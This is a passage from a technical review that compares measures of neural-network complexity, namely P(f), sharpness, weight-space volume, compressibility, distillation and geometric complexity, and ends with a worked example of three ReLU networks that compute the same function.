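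Zhang and colleagues also followed one digit network through training. It reached zero training error after 140 passes through the data. Its sharpness then kept falling as its confidence grew, while P(f) stayed constant. Later they rescaled two layers by a factor of 5.9. Sharpness rose abruptly, but P(f) didn't change until the next training steps, when the steep gradients briefly pushed the network off its solution. With a factor of 5.0, sharpness also rose abruptly, but P(f) didn't change.

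These results support P(f) over sharpness, but the mislabelled images make this an easier test for P(f). The list f includes the predictions on the test images, and learning wrong labels probably makes those predictions more irregular, which both raises the test error and lowers P(f). The experiment shows that P(f) can detect large differences of this kind, but it is weaker evidence about small differences between well-trained networks.

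### The chance of landing near a trained network

A language model assigns probabilities to thousands of possible next tokens, so random weights will practically never reproduce those probabilities exactly. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead estimate the chance that random weights land near the trained weights and behave almost the same way. They measure the change in behaviour by the *KL divergence*, the average number of extra nats needed when outcomes drawn from the original network's predictions are encoded with the changed network's probabilities. Like Bushnaq and colleagues' behavioural loss, the divergence compares predictions rather than losses.

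Their region contains every point that one can reach from the trained weights in a straight line without the divergence exceeding a cutoff. To estimate its size, they pick a random direction and search for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. In n dimensions,

volume = volume of the unit ball × average of rⁿ over all directions.

The average is very hard to estimate when n is large, because a few rare directions dominate it. For example, the region might be a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with a half-width of 1 in 500 dimensions and 0.1 in the other 500. A typical random direction gives r = 0.141, but a ball of the same volume would have a radius of 0.316, so a typical estimate is too small by a factor of about 10³⁵². The chance of overestimating by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k, so in practice the method gives a lower bound on the volume.

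Scherlis and Belrose improve the bound with *importance sampling*. They sample more often from directions in which the region is likely to be long, then correct for the uneven sampling. For large networks, they find these directions from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps. On a small network, they were surprised that using the full Hessian to choose directions worked hardly better than uniform sampling, although using only its diagonal entries worked much better.

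Because ordinary volume can be infinite, Scherlis and Belrose weight the region by the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the weights. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that a random draw from this distribution has a one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸) chance of landing within 0.01 nats of the trained network. This corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. Storing the weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers takes fewer bits, so the estimate is a loose upper limit on the model's description length.

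The estimates are more useful for comparing networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image networks with 3.4 million weights and "poisoned" one by rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network fitted its ordinary training data but generalised worse. By the end of training its region was smaller, even when they measured divergence only on ordinary training images. Earlier in training it had the larger region because it had learned less, so a large region can belong to a network that has learned little.

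The method needs only forward passes, and Scherlis and Belrose often used just 100 directions. But the result depends on the weights as well as the behaviour. Rescaling two layers of different sizes changes the region's ordinary volume. Gaussian weighting doesn't remove this dependence, because rescaling moves the region to weights with a different probability.

They also varied the cutoff and found that the estimated volume was roughly proportional to the cutoff to the power n/2, as it would be if every direction were curved. But the sampling method can produce this exponent whatever the true one is. Almost every random direction has some component along a curved one, so r is proportional to the square root of the cutoff even when half of the directions are flat. The result therefore doesn't show that the networks lack degenerate directions.

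### How coarsely one can store the weights

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested whether the learning coefficient predicts how far a network can be compressed. They first proved that, when the model can represent the true distribution exactly, some code for the data and model together has a length that exceeds the shortest possible average by only λ log n plus smaller terms. Functions that take up more of weight space have shorter descriptions under this code, just as they have higher P(f).

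To connect this with practical compression, they consider rounding d weights to a grid. If a grid cell must have no more volume than the basin at loss tolerance ε, each weight needs about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits.

They call this argument less formal, and one weakness is that a cube doesn't fit inside a long, thin region of the same volume. The formula also gives unrealistically small numbers. For their main tolerance of 0.5, it gives at most half a bit per weight, because λ can't exceed d/2, but choosing between even two values takes one bit. At best, the formula suggests that networks with a larger λ need finer rounding.

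They tested this on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They limited all the weights to one range, chosen to give the lowest loss, and rounded them to evenly spaced values within it. They found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a linear fit between this number and the estimated learning coefficient had an R² of at least 0.98 for each model.

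The fit is good, but both quantities rise during training, and any two quantities that grow steadily could fit a line well. A plot of the critical number against the training step looks similar. Comparing different models at the same loss would be a harder test.

The two measurements may also both depend on curvature. Rounding to a spacing of Δ adds an error with variance of about Δ²/12 to each weight, so under the quadratic approximation it raises the loss by about Δ²/24 times the Hessian trace. The learning coefficient estimates used a pull of strength γ = 300 towards the trained weights and an inverse temperature of b = 30. With these settings, the estimator's formula for a quadratic loss implies that a direction needs a curvature of 10 to contribute half of its true share. A loss rise of 0.5 is probably too large for the quadratic approximation to be accurate, but comparing the critical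 number with the trace would show whether the learning coefficient adds information beyond the trace.

Other kinds of compression gave weaker results:

- When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher estimates mostly tolerated less compression, but the relation levelled off late in training for the largest model.
- Noise proportional to each weight gave mostly the expected pattern, while noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated one.
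- Removing attention heads at random gave results too irregular to compare with the estimates.

Rounding takes little compute because it only requires evaluating the loss repeatedly. One estimate of the learning coefficient for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU.

### Whether a smaller network can imitate it

In *distillation*, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". If identical students are trained in the same way on different teachers, the teacher that is easier to imitate may be computing a simpler function. This comparison uses only the teachers' outputs, so reparameterising a teacher does not affect the result. However, the result depends on which functions the student can easily learn, and each teacher requires training another network.

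Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, used this test alongside Hessian measurements. The networks had to distinguish sprays of particles produced by gluons from those produced by W bosons. Both teachers were transformers with about 1.26 million weights, and the student had about 0.49 million. One teacher had an extra penalty for changing its output when the particles underwent a random *Lorentz boost*, the transformation between observers moving at different speeds.

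The two kinds of teacher had almost the same accuracy, about 94%. The penalised teacher's Hessian trace was 0.119 times the other's, and its largest eigenvalue 0.079 times. The student imitated the penalised teacher faster and with a smaller final error. Here curvature and distillation both indicated that the penalised teacher was simpler, and the penalised networks also did better on particles they hadn't trained on.

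This is limited evidence that low curvature means a simple function. Glowacki trained three networks of each kind but used only the best of each for the Hessian and distillation measurements. The penalty could also have caused both results directly. The error was the mean squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits, so halving both networks' logits would cut it to a quarter without simplifying the boundary between the classes. The penalty encourages smaller logits because they also reduce the change in output under a boost. Dividing the error by the variance of the teacher's logits would remove this effect.

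### How steeply the outputs change with the inputs

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, measure complexity in the sense of roughness. If f(x) is the vector of logits for input x, the *geometric complexity* is

the average over training inputs of ‖∇ₓf(x)‖²,

where the squared norm adds up the squares of the slopes of every logit with respect to every input. For a linear function f(x) = Ax + b, it is the sum of the squared entries of A. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, so its geometric complexity is an average over these regions, weighted by how many training inputs each contains. A large batch of inputs is enough for a good estimate.

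This number stays the same when the weights change but the function does not. It does depend on the units of the inputs and on the network's confidence. Multiplying all the logits by 5 makes it 25 times as large. The function norm that Cheng and colleagues used also grows with the logits, but it measures their size rather than their slope.

Geometric complexity also measures only part of what we might mean by roughness. A zigzag whose slope alternates between 1 and −1 has the same geometric complexity as a straight line with slope 1. A network can vary sharply between training inputs without affecting its geometric complexity. A function with a short description can also have high geometric complexity. For example, sin(1000x) has an average squared slope of about 500,000. An earlier paper, *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021), nevertheless likens the measure to Kolmogorov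 complexity and description length.

When Dherin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. Stronger weight decay also lowered geometric complexity. This fits Granziol's result for logistic regression, where weight decay made the function smoother but the loss more sharply curved.

As network width increased, test loss and geometric complexity both rose and then fell again, so the widest networks did not have the most complex functions by this measure. Adding geometric complexity to the loss as a penalty improved test accuracy. Training with more incorrect labels lowered geometric complexity, which is harder to interpret, but perhaps happens because noisy labels make a network less confident.

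Later work has mostly adopted the measure without further testing its meaning. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) uses a version averaged over the whole input space and cites a 2023 study by Munn and colleagues as evidence that the measure correlates with generalisation. It justifies the measure as an approximation to the volume of the function's graph, but this approximation is accurate only for gentle slopes. For example, a line with slope 3 over an interval of length 1 has a length of 3.16, while the approximation gives 5.5.

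### One function with three sets of weights

Three small networks show how these measures respond when the weights differ but the function, max(x, 0), stays the same. The first has one input and one hidden ReLU, with both weights equal to 1. The second has two identical hidden ReLUs, each with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of ½. The third is the second with its incoming weights multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights divided by 10.

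The only training example is x = 1, y = 1, and the loss is half the squared error. For P(f), the weights have a standard normal distribution, and any output between 0.9 and 1.1 at x = 1 counts as the same function. When the weights are rounded, they all use the same grid, and the output at x = 1 must stay within that range.

| Measure | One unit | Duplicated unit | Duplicated unit, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
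| Hessian trace | 2 | 2.5 | 200.005 |
| Learning coefficient | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| −log₂P(f) | 6.2 bits | 5.5 bits | 5.5 bits |
| Grid values needed for rounding | 3 | 3 | 93 |
| Geometric complexity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rescaling raises the number of grid values from 3 to 93 because one grid must hold both the large incoming weights and the small outgoing ones. If each layer has its own range, three values are enough again. Rescaling also changes the region that Scherlis and Belrose measure. An outgoing weight can move by 0.1 in the first duplicated network before the output leaves the permitted range, but by only 0.01 in the rescaled one.

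P(f) doesn't change with rescaling, but it rises when we add the second unit, because random weights then have more ways to give an output close to 1. It can therefore rank functions within one architecture, but differences between architectures reflect both the complexity of the function and the size of the network. Geometric complexity and distillation avoid this problem because they use only the network's outputs.
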